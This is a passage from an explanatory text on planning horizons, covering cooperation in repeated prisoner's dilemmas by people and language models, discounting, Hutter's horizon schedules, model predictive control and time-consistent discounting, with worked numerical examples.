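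Earlier studies disagreed about whether experience raises or lowers cooperation. Embrey and colleagues re-analysed five of them, with 340 participants, and found that learning to use threshold strategies raises cooperation in early rounds while unraveling lowers it in later ones. Which effect dominates depends on the payoffs and how many matches people play. They also fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated up to 1,000 matches. In the simulations, cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four conditions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, though this is a projection from at most 30 matches.

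How quickly players can react also matters. In an experiment by Friedman and Oprea (2012), *A Continuous Dilemma*, pairs played for 60 seconds and could change their action at any moment. Although everyone knew when the minute would end, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most conditions. It was less than half that when the experimenters divided the minute into eight rounds, and close to zero in one-shot games. Defecting first gains a player very little if the other can respond almost at once.

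Reputation explains at most part of this cooperation. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative participants from their simulations, unraveling sped up only a little. In an experiment by Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) that ruled out reputation-building, cooperation still rose when players could see their partners' past choices. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had participants play against robots they knew would use grim trigger, and found that some had a persistent bias towards cooperation. Misjudging partners does not fully explain the cooperation either, since Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that participants' stated expectations of what the other player would do were generally accurate.

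The evidence on uncertain endings is weaker. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared four conditions with ten pairs of students in each. One group knew that the match would last 22 rounds, and another knew only that it would last at least 22. In the other two groups, the match continued after round 22 with probability 1/6 or 5/6. With the payoffs they used, the threshold probability of continuing was 4/13, or about 0.31, so cooperation should have been stable only in the 5/6 group.

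Over the first 22 rounds, the cooperation rates were 42%, 51%, 60% and 61%, in the order above, and the differences were not statistically significant. Cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds only when players knew the end. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in the 22-round averages. Among the pairs that knew the end, the number of cooperative choices ranged from 1 to 44 out of 44. The random ending also applied only after round 22, so players in the 1/6 group would have had to reason back through 22 rounds to see why they should defect at the start.

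Each pair played only one match, and Embrey and colleagues found that unraveling takes many matches. A later version of the study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (2011), likewise suggests that people may need repeated matches before backward induction affects how they play. It also reports that cooperation increased with the expected length of the game.

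Knowing the minimum discount factor for cooperation would not be enough to predict agents' conduct. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players while keeping this minimum constant. Cooperation still fell as the groups grew.

### Experiments with language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google played against each other and against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. The payoffs were those in the first table of this section. Before each move, each model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after that round. It then wrote a short explanation and chose its move. This table gives the share of cooperative choices for each end probability.

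| Model | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | 47.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9% | 80.2% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable when the chance of the game ending after each round is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less at 75%, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most. In the 75% tournament, successful players multiplied after each phase at the expense of the others, and GPT-4o mini died out.

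Gemini's explanations suggest that its estimate of the horizon affected its choices. In the 75% tournament, 146 of 148 sampled explanations mentioned the horizon. Gemini cooperated in only one of those 146 cases, after miscalculating the expected match length as four rounds instead of 1.33.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so small differences mean little. The mix of opponents also changed during a tournament, and a model may cooperate less simply because it meets more defectors. This matters for the comparison between 10% and 25%, but it can hardly explain Gemini's collapse at 75%, where about three quarters of all choices are opening moves, made before a model has seen how its opponent plays. The models are also small and date from 2025 or earlier.

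Memorisation is harder to rule out. The prisoner's dilemma is among the most widely discussed games in the social sciences, and in the explanation with the miscalculation, Gemini cited tit-for-tat's past success. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were not relying on memorisation, because they faced unfamiliar opponents and random endings, and played differently from one another despite presumably having learned from the same literature. This is good evidence that they were not copying one fixed strategy. But "cooperate if the game will probably continue, otherwise defect" is also textbook advice, and a model that had merely memorised it would produce much the same results as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

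A sharper test would keep the end probability at 25% and raise the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2.5. The threshold for δ then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and cooperation is no longer stable. A model that calculates the threshold should start to defect, while one that relies on the rule of thumb would behave as before.

The opposite check changes the payoffs but not the threshold, for example by multiplying all the payoffs by ten. As its title indicates, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) finds that the scale of the payoffs influences cooperation. If so, part of what looks like a response to the horizon in such experiments may depend on how the experimenter presents the game.

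## Discounting as a gradual horizon

In a repeated game that may end after any round, the chance of continuing acts like a discount factor. The same is true for a single agent, so γ can be read as the chance that the agent continues after each step.

### A constant chance of ending

Suppose an agent wants the largest total reward and does not discount at all, but its task ends for good with probability 1 − γ after every step. It always receives r₁. It receives r₂ only if the task survives the first step, which has probability γ, and r₃ only if the task survives two steps, which has probability γ². The expected total is therefore

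r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent that runs forever with γ = 0.9 makes the same choices as one that gives every reward full weight but has a 10% chance of stopping after each step, because the second agent's expected total reward equals the first's discounted total. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a robot that can break down.

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies this reading to a process that a controller adjusts once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain 175,200 hours, so γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 and γ is about 0.999998. An engineer who chose γ = 0.99 would be treating the process as if it lasted 100 hours on average.

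The chance that an episode ends at a given step need not be constant. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) sets the weight of step h equal to the probability that the episode lasts at least h steps. A fixed end date is a special case. If the risk per step is constant but unknown, the weights fall more slowly than powers of γ, because surviving many steps is evidence that the risk is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives hyperbolic weights in this way.

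*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that the equivalence fails when the agent can influence the risk. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 per step and survives each step with probability 0.9 if it drives fast, and earns 0.8 and survives with probability 0.95 if it drives slowly. Driving fast yields an expected total of 1/0.1 = 10, and driving slowly yields 0.8/0.05 = 16. Any single discount factor applied to both speeds would favour driving fast, because the fast robot earns more at every step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a random end date that the agent cannot influence from a survival probability that depends on the state and action.

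### Impatience and convenience

An agent may also discount because it cares less about later rewards, even if it is certain to receive them. Economists add that an early reward may be worth more because one can invest it. At 5% interest, $1 today becomes $1.05 in a year, so $1 received in a year is worth about 95 cents today.

Otherwise identical agents with the same γ choose the same policy whatever their reason for discounting, but the reason affects how they should respond to new information. If engineers cut a robot's risk of breaking down from 10% to 5% per step, its γ should rise from 0.9 to 0.95 if γ represents the chance of surviving each step, but would stay at 0.9 if γ represents impatience.

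Others discount only to keep an infinite sum finite. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* calls this justification unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain what γ means. The justification also provides no basis for choosing 0.99 over 0.9, although the two can lead to very different conduct. Boutilier and colleagues likewise advise checking that discounting suits the problem.

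In a task that is bound to end, the sum of rewards is finite without discounting, and adding a discount factor changes the goal. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that maximising a discounted reward for success then differs from maximising the probability of success, because discounting favours early success. For example, suppose one plan succeeds after one step with probability 0.8 and another succeeds after 20 steps with probability 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the quick plan has a discounted value of 0.79 and the more reliable one only 0.74.

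### How far ahead the weight lies

Hutter measures the effective horizon of a discounted objective by the number of steps that contain half of the total weight. After h steps, a share γʰ of the weight remains, so this horizon is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). The other common measure, 1/(1 − γ), is the sum of all the weights.

| γ | Half-weight span | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps containing 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
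| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 692.8 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

On the survival reading, the half-weight span is roughly the median lifetime and 1/(1 − γ) is the mean. The mean is longer because a few agents survive a very long time.

Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a fair summary if rewards are similar in size. However, a reward 100 steps away still has 0.6% of its full weight, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance outweighs a reward of 5 now. An agent with a fixed horizon of 20 steps would ignore the distant reward.

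The spans also depend on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, half the weight lies within 69 seconds for a controller that acts once a second, and within 69 days for one that acts once a day.

### Why no discount factor is enough for every task

For any γ below 1, there are tasks in which the agent gives up unlimited later reward for very little now. For example, the agent might choose between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting n steps from now. The endless stream is worth γⁿ/(1 − γ), which falls below 1 if n is large enough. An agent with γ = 0.9 prefers the single reward if the stream starts 22 or more steps from now. The threshold rises to 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and 6,905 at γ = 0.999.

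The agent chooses correctly by its own standard. If γ reflects a real risk of ending, the agent is right to take the single reward, because it would probably end before receiving the stream. The choice is poor only for someone who cares about the distant future more than γ implies.

Discounting can also stop an agent from learning. Hutter cites results on slot-machine problems in which, for any γ below 1, even the best policy can settle on an inferior machine for good. Suppose one machine always pays 0.9. The other pays either 1 every time or nothing ever, and the agent assigns probability p to the first possibility. A single pull would settle the question, but the agent tries it only if

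p > 0.9(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.9γ)

The threshold is 47% for γ = 0.9, 8% for γ = 0.99 and 0.9% for γ = 0.999. If the agent's probability that the unfamiliar machine is better falls below the threshold, it never pulls that machine and never learns what it pays. If the machine is actually better, the agent loses 0.1 at every step forever. Moving γ closer to 1 lowers the threshold, but it stays above zero for every γ below 1, and taking the limit γ → 1 raises separate complications.

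### The stock example with discounting

In the stock example, an agent with stock s that adds a unit gives up a reward of s now. If it collects from then on, every later reward is larger by 1, which is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). So the agent should add as long as

s < γ/(1 − γ)

The agent stops adding to its stock at 9 units if γ = 0.9 and at 99 if γ = 0.99. At either threshold, adding one more unit would leave the discounted total unchanged. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts with one unit adds eight times and then collects 9 at every step, for a discounted total of 38.7. Stopping at 5 would yield 32.8, and continuing to 20 would yield 27.0.

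The rule depends only on the stock, so the policy is stationary, and the agent never enters a final stretch in which investing is no longer worthwhile. With exactly 101 steps to run, the agent adds 50 times, whereas with γ = 0.99, which corresponds to an average life of 100 steps, it adds 98 times. If the discounting agent is still running after 50 steps, its expected remaining life is as long as it was at the start, so it has as much reason to invest as before.

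The same policy therefore leads to very different outcomes under the two readings of γ. An impatient agent that cannot die is certain to reach a stock of 99 and collect it forever. A mortal agent has only a 37% chance of surviving the 98 steps before it collects anything, so nearly two thirds of such agents end with nothing. The policy still has the highest expected total, about 3,697, compared with 100 for an agent that collects from the start.

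### Horizons that grow with age

With a constant γ, the agent looks equally far ahead at every age. With other weights fixed to calendar dates, it can look further ahead as it ages. Suppose step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). From step 1, a reward ten steps ahead counts only 1.5% as much as an immediate one. From step 100, a reward ten steps ahead counts 83% as much, and from step 1,000 it counts 98% as much. This happens because the weights of later dates differ proportionally less from one another. Each date keeps its weight, so the agent has no reason to abandon an earlier plan as it ages.

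The formulas in this table come from Hutter's comparison of discount sequences, and the last two columns apply them to particular ages. The spans for the last two sequences are approximations that become more accurate as age increases.

| Sequence | Weight of step k | Half-weight span at step k | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, ending at step 2,000 | 1, then 0 | (2,001 − k)/2 | 951 | 501 |
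| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ᵏ | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, with exponent 1.5 | 1/k¹·⁵ | 3k | 300 | 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln²k) | k² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The slower the weights fall, the faster the horizon grows. But if they fall only as fast as 1/k, their sum is infinite and no finite number of steps contains half of it.

A growing horizon solves the slot-machine problem above. With quadratic weights, the agent tries the unfamiliar machine at step k if p exceeds 0.9/(1 + 0.1k), which is about 8% at step 100 and 0.9% at step 1,000. The threshold falls towards zero, so the agent eventually tries the machine unless it is certain that the machine pays nothing. Hutter reports more generally that, with quadratic weights, a suitable learning agent eventually performs as well as one that knew its surroundings from the start, both in slot-machine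 problems and in MDPs where no mistake is permanent.

If the stock in the example has an upper limit of 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.9 never goes beyond 9. An agent with quadratic weights eventually reaches 1,000, because once the step number exceeds its stock, adding another unit is worth more than the reward it gives up. Without an upper limit, the agent with quadratic weights could add and collect on alternate steps, and its weighted rewards would add up to infinity, whereas γ = 0.99 gives a finite total even if the stock grows by one unit at every step. Hutter's results require bounded rewards, so they do not cover a stock without a limit.

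### Hutter's case for and against each horizon

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) looks for a horizon that would suit an agent in any environment. A fixed end date is correct if the agent's lifespan is known, but it rarely is. Geometric discounting is appropriate if the agent has a constant chance of surviving each step. Without such a known risk, it only replaces one arbitrary time scale, the lifespan, with another, 1/(1 − γ).

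Power weights avoid a fixed time scale because the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this plausible for people too, since at age k they usually don't plan for more than about the next k years. He thinks such weights might be enough for all practical purposes, but he is uneasy about limiting foresight from the start.

In 2003 Hutter therefore preferred what he calls the universal discount. It gives step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants a more short-sighted agent can still get one by making later rewards smaller. However, no algorithm can compute K(k) for every k, so the weights are more useful in theory than in software. In his 2006 paper, Hutter advocates 1/k² instead.

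Removing the limit altogether can leave an agent with no reward. Hutter, who sums up the problem as "Immortal agents are lazy," imagines an agent that earns l days of holiday for every √l consecutive days of work and is rewarded only for the holidays. With 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it plans for ever longer lives, it keeps postponing the holiday and never earns any reward.

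Growing horizons have a weakness that Hutter's comparison doesn't show: an agent with quadratic weights is extremely short-sighted early on. At step 1, the present step has as much weight as all later steps together, so the agent might accept a small reward that ruins its future. Its later foresight can't undo permanent damage, and Hutter mentions losing an arm as an example of the irreversible events in real environments. Starting the count at step 1,000 instead of step 1 would reduce the problem, but it would bring back an arbitrary time scale.

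Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought it might be unimportant as long as the horizon is large and simple to describe, such as 2 to the power of 65,536 steps, or it might be a central problem for planning in any AI system.

### Short horizons for inaccurate models

An agent with a flawed model of the world can gain by planning with a lower γ than the one in its objective. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to overfitting, in which a flexible method fits noise in its data.

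Suppose the planner knows the rewards but must estimate the transition probabilities from data. With a planning γ of 0, only immediate rewards matter, so barring ties, the planner chooses the same policy whatever its estimates. As the planning γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, and errors in the data have more chances to make a bad one look best. With ten states and two actions, the number of policies that could be optimal grows from 1 to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible.

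Jiang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2SAP/δ) / (2n) )

Here γₑ is the evaluation discount factor, γ is the planning discount factor, and R is the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of observations for each action in each state. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which is zero when γ = γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with a flawed model, which grows with γ but shrinks with more data.

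The bound explains why an intermediate γ may be best, but it is too loose to determine which one. If R = 1 and γₑ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, and the first term alone is 90 at γ = 0.9.

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions and judged all policies at γ = 0.99. The planner built its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each, then planned with values of γ between 0 and 0.99. The average best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65. At γ = 0.65, half of the weight on rewards lies within the first two steps, compared with the first 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

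Such short horizons probably work better in random problems than in many real ones. Each action in the experiment led to a random mixture of five of the ten states, so its consequences soon faded and a planner lost little by ignoring them. In the stock example, by contrast, an agent that planned with γ = 0.65 would stop at a stock of 2 and, judged at γ = 0.99, earn 198 out of a possible 3,697. With an accurate model, a shorter horizon saves computation but can't improve the result. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* studies this case and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss.

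Too little computation can also limit a planner. Jiang and colleagues tested a tree-search method that had an accurate simulator but could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. An intermediate search depth performed best in each case, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

*POMRL* (2022) also finds that the best planning horizon lengthens as the number of observations per action grows. Results on search depth in larger learned models are less consistent, perhaps because prediction errors build up at different rates. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right and errors persist, a ten-step prediction is right about 60% of the time and a fifty-step prediction only about 8%. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that looking further ahead did not always help in an experiment that kept the trained model fixed and varied only the planning horizon.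 In *Efficient Dynamics Modeling in Interactive Environments with Koopman Theory* (2023), by contrast, planning worked better with 20 predicted steps than with 5, although 5 steps worked better when the same kind of model was used only to help train a policy.

The best horizon may also vary within a single task, since a model can be accurate in familiar situations and poor elsewhere. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) had the agent learn how much error its model accumulates around each state and set its planning horizon accordingly. Their method learned more efficiently than those they compared it with.

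## A horizon that moves forward with the agent

An agent can also plan over a window of fixed length that moves forward with it, which is called receding-horizon planning. The end of the window never gets closer, so such an agent can keep revising its plans even when nothing unforeseen happens. The replanning agent in the first section, for example, always planned to leave two steps later and never did.

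### The procedure and its uses

Control engineers call the method model predictive control. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, describes the basic loop:

1. Take the current state as the starting point.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of N actions with the lowest total cost, which may include a terminal cost for the state at the end of the sequence.
3. Carry out the first action and discard the rest.
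4. Repeat from the new state.

The controller only solves problems of N steps, even if the plant it controls runs for decades. The method can also keep states and actions within limits, such as the highest safe temperature of a reactor, which Grüne gives as one reason for its popularity in industry. Propoi described it in 1963 and others reinvented it several times in that decade, but computers were too slow for it to have much impact. In the 1970s engineers applied it successfully to chemical plants, where the processes change slowly enough to leave time for the calculation.

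Game-playing programs work similarly. A chess program searches a limited number of moves ahead, makes one move and searches again after the opponent's reply. The best-known example in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of examining them all.

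### The stock example with a moving window

In the stock example, an agent with n steps left should add a unit if n is greater than its stock plus one. For an agent with an 11-step moving window, n is always 11, so it adds as long as its stock is below 10. This table shows how its plan changes as its stock grows to 10.

| Step | Stock | Additions still planned | Stock at which the plan stops |
|---|---|---|---|
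| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

(At even-numbered steps two plans tie, and both begin by adding until the stock reaches 10. At 10, adding and collecting are equally good, and we can assume that the agent collects.)

The agent first plans to add five times and start collecting at step 6. But at step 6 it again has 11 steps ahead of it, so it adds more. It starts collecting at step 10, with 10 units.

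If the task really ends after 11 steps, the agent earns only 20 by changing its plan, compared with 36 for keeping to its first one. If the task continues, the agent collects 10 per step instead of 6, and its running total is ahead from step 16 on. In a task of 101 steps it earns 920, which is more than the 576 from the first plan but far below the 2,601 available to an agent that knows when the task will end.

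An agent with a window of H steps stops at H − 1 units. A discounting agent stops at γ/(1 − γ) units, which is the same number if 1/(1 − γ) = H. The 11-step window therefore leads to the same conduct as γ = 10/11, or about 0.91, so in this case the moving window does no more harm than ordinary discounting.

### A reward that the agent always postpones

An agent with a moving horizon can do much worse. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can take a reward once, at a time of its choosing, and receives nothing while it waits. The reward at step t is t/(t + 1), so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3.

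Suppose the agent has a two-step window and gives both steps full weight. At step 1 it can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. It keeps waiting at every later step and never receives anything. A longer window doesn't help, because the agent then plans to take the reward at the last step of the window, which keeps moving away. An agent with a one-step window takes 1/2 immediately, so lengthening the horizon from one step to two reduces the total reward from 1/2 to zero.

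An agent with a constant discount factor does stop. This table gives the value, seen from step 1, of taking the reward at each of the first four steps when γ = 0.9.

| Step | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 0.583 |

The agent plans to take 3/4 at step 3. When step 3 comes, it compares 0.75 now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting one more step, and it keeps to the plan. For any γ, waiting at step t is worthwhile only if

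(t + 1)² < 1/(1 − γ)

The agent stops at step 3 if γ = 0.9 and at step 31 if γ = 0.999.

Combining a moving window with discounting also works here. If the two-step agent discounts the second step by 0.9, it makes the same comparisons and stops at step 3. The problem arises when the window gives every step full weight, because the agent then loses nothing by delaying within it.

Hutter had earlier used almost the same example to criticize the moving windows of chess programs. Lattimore and Hutter write that serious cases seem rare in practice in game playing, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

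### Which discount schedules are time consistent

An agent is time consistent if it later still wants to carry out its earlier plan, as long as nothing unforeseen has happened. Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which schedules of weights have this property in every environment. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

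d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t) for every t from k on

In other words, the weights may all grow or shrink together as time passes, but their ratios must stay the same.

One direction of the proof is simple. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best. For the other direction, suppose the ratio between the weights of two dates changes. For example, at step 1 a reward at step 10 counts twice as much as one at step 11, but by step 10 it counts three times as much. An agent choosing between 1 at step 10 and 2.5 at step 11 prefers the later reward at step 1, because 2.5 is more than 2, but prefers the earlier one at step 10, because 2.5 is less than 3. Whenever a ratio changes, some pair of rewards produces a reversal like this.

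The theorem allows many schedules besides the geometric one. It allows a fixed end date, since each date keeps its weight of 1 or 0. It also allows the quadratic weights from the previous section and any others that belong to calendar dates. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gives the example of a glass of champagne on 26 September. Any extra weight he gives that day because it is his birthday stays the same as the day approaches, but a weight that depends on how far off the day is changes.

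Weights that depend only on delay slide forward with the agent, and here the theorem leaves a single family. Let w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights for delays of 0, 1, 2 and more steps. Seen from step 1, rewards at steps 2 and 3 have weights w₁ and w₂. Seen from step 2, the same rewards have weights w₀ and w₁. Consistency requires

w₂/w₁ = w₁/w₀

and the same argument for later dates shows that each weight must be the same multiple of the one before. If we call this multiple γ, the weights are proportional to 1, γ, γ², …, which is geometric discounting. Strotz had already proved this for continuous time. The two-step window fails the test because its weights are 1, 1, 0, with ratios of 1 and then 0.

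Hyperbolic discounting fails too. It gives a reward after a delay of n steps the weight 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience. Economists use it to explain why many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2 per day, the $110 is worth 15.3 at first and the $100 is worth 14.3, so the person plans to wait for the larger payment. On the thirtieth day, the $110 is worth 91.7 and the $100 is worth 100. The preference switches five days before the first payment is due.

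Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, judged by the agent's weights at the first step, essentially by adding up how much the weights change from each step to the next. Rounding errors in a geometric schedule, or cutting it off far enough ahead, therefore matter little. The bound doesn't guarantee a small loss for the agent with the two-step window, because at every step a date's weight jumps from 0 to 1.

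### An experiment with three kinds of weights

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested these predictions in a simulation where an agent moves around a ring of states. At every step, the agent can return to the starting state and collect a reward of 4, or move one state forward for no reward. Moving forward six times in a row earns 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always moves forward earns 33,000, and one that always takes the small reward earns 792.

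The agent knew the ring perfectly, so it had nothing to learn. It planned with Monte Carlo tree search. For geometric and hyperbolic weights it looked 10 steps ahead with 10,000 samples, and for power weights it looked 7 steps ahead with 100,000 samples. Lamont and colleagues recorded the agent's plan at every step and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one planned a step earlier.

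| Weights | Setting | Conduct | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | always takes 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | switches erratically | – | 0 |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1.0 | always moves forward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | always takes 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | always takes 4 but plans to stop | 792 | 200 |
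| Hyperbolic | κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | always moves forward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power | exponent 1.01 | takes 4 at first, later moves forward | 15,412 | 0 |

At every step, the agent with κ = 1.8 planned to take 4 once more and then make the six moves to the large reward. Because it renewed this plan each time, it took 4 throughout and never started toward the large reward. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

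The qualitative results agree with the theorem, since only hyperbolic weights produced inconsistent actions. The numbers are less reliable, because the planner was only approximate. For geometric weights we can work out the exact switching point. One trip around the ring takes six steps and is worth 1000γ⁵, while staying for those six steps is worth 4(1 + γ + … + γ⁵). The agent should therefore set out if

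250γ⁵ > 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵

which holds for γ above about 0.363. The ten-step search limit doesn't change this, since the trip fits within it and both options leave the agent free to collect 4 afterwards.

At γ = 0.4 the trip is worth 10.2 and staying is worth 6.6, so the agent should have gone, but it stayed. Lamont and colleagues attribute its erratic behavior at γ = 0.5 to search errors and the small difference in value between the two policies. But the trip is worth 31.3 there and staying 7.9, so the search errors must have been large, probably because random sampling seldom finds the large reward. After a first move forward, only one in 32 random continuations makes the other five moves needed to reach it.

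The hyperbolic results are harder to explain. A larger κ should make the agent more short-sighted, but the paper reports the opposite, perhaps because of a reversed inequality sign. An exact planner also wouldn't procrastinate at κ = 1.8, where setting out at once is worth 100 and waiting one step first is worth about 89. It would procrastinate only for κ above about 8.1. At κ = 10, the next seven steps are worth 19.7 if the agent sets out now and 20.4 if it takes the reward of 4 first. The agent faces the same comparison at every step, so it never leaves. Hyperbolic weights can therefore cause procrastination in this ring, but the value of κ at which it appeared was due more to the planner than to the weights.

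With power weights, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated, and eventually always moved forward. The long delay again seems to come from the search, though Lamont and colleagues attribute the pattern to a horizon that grows with age. The horizon does grow, but at an exponent of 1.01 it is already long enough at step 1, when the large reward is worth 164 and six small ones are worth 9.7, so an exact planner would have set out immediately.

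### Conditions at the end of the window

Control engineers have a way to prevent endless postponement when there is a state the system should reach. Grüne assumes that every step away from this target has a positive cost and that staying at the target costs nothing. The engineer adds two things to the planning problem. One is a terminal constraint: the plan must end inside a chosen region around the target. The other is a terminal cost F, which must satisfy a condition at every state x in the region. Some action there must keep the system inside the region and lead to a state x′ with

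F(x′) ≤ F(x) − (cost of the action in x)

The target alone can serve as the region, with F = 0.

To see why this works, suppose the controller has just carried out the first step of its plan. It could keep the rest of the plan and add one more step inside the terminal region. By the condition on F, this extended plan costs no more than the old plan minus the cost of the completed step, and the controller's new plan costs no more than the extended one. The planned cost therefore falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. It can't fall below zero, so the system must approach the target. The extended plan is also permitted, so the controller always has at least one permitted plan. Grüne credits *Constrained model predictive control* (2000), a survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, as probably the first paper to develop these conditions systematically.

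Suppose a machine has a fault that causes a loss of 1 per step until someone repairs it. The repair takes one step and causes a loss of 5, including that step's loss from the fault. With a three-step window and no terminal constraint, the total loss is 3 if the controller leaves the fault and 5 if it repairs it, so it leaves the fault at every step, forever. If the plan must end with a working machine, the total loss is 5 for repairing now, 6 for repairing at the second step and 7 for repairing at the third, so the controller repairs the machine now.

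A longer window is the other solution. With six steps or more, leaving the fault unrepaired has a total cost of at least 6, so the controller repairs it without any constraint. More generally, Grüne shows that a long enough window brings the system to the target if the cost of the best plan stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost of a single step. His formula for a sufficient length gives exactly six steps for the faulty machine.

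Both guarantees depend on a penalty for delay. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, waiting carries no penalty, and a terminal constraint would not change the agent's behavior. The two-step agent already plans to end with the reward, but never takes it.

Terminal constraints can also leave the controller with no permitted plan if the window is too short to reach the terminal region from its current state. Even when a permitted plan exists, the best one may perform much worse than the best infinite-horizon plan, although the gap closes as the window grows. Grüne's results also assume an accurate model.

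### Estimates at the end of the window

Where there is no target to aim for, a planner can add an estimate of everything that comes after the window, as chess programs do when they score positions. For a discounted problem, there is a limit on how much this planner can lose. Let V* be the true optimal value of each state, v₀ the planner's estimate, and ‖V* − v₀‖ the largest error in any state. If the agent looks h steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again, its loss compared with the best policy is at most

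2γʰ‖V* − v₀‖ / (1 − γ)

The bound combines two facts. Efroni and colleagues explain that looking h steps ahead with the estimate v₀ is the same as looking one step ahead with a better estimate, obtained from v₀ by h − 1 rounds of backward induction. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the better estimate is off by at most γʰ⁻¹‖V* − v₀‖. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives the second fact, that an agent looking one step ahead with an estimate off by ε loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

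Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 10. If the estimate is off by at most 1, a window of 29 steps keeps the loss below 1. If the planner uses zero for every state, the error may be as large as 10, and the same guarantee requires 51 steps. At γ = 0.99, the two windows grow to 528 and 986 steps.

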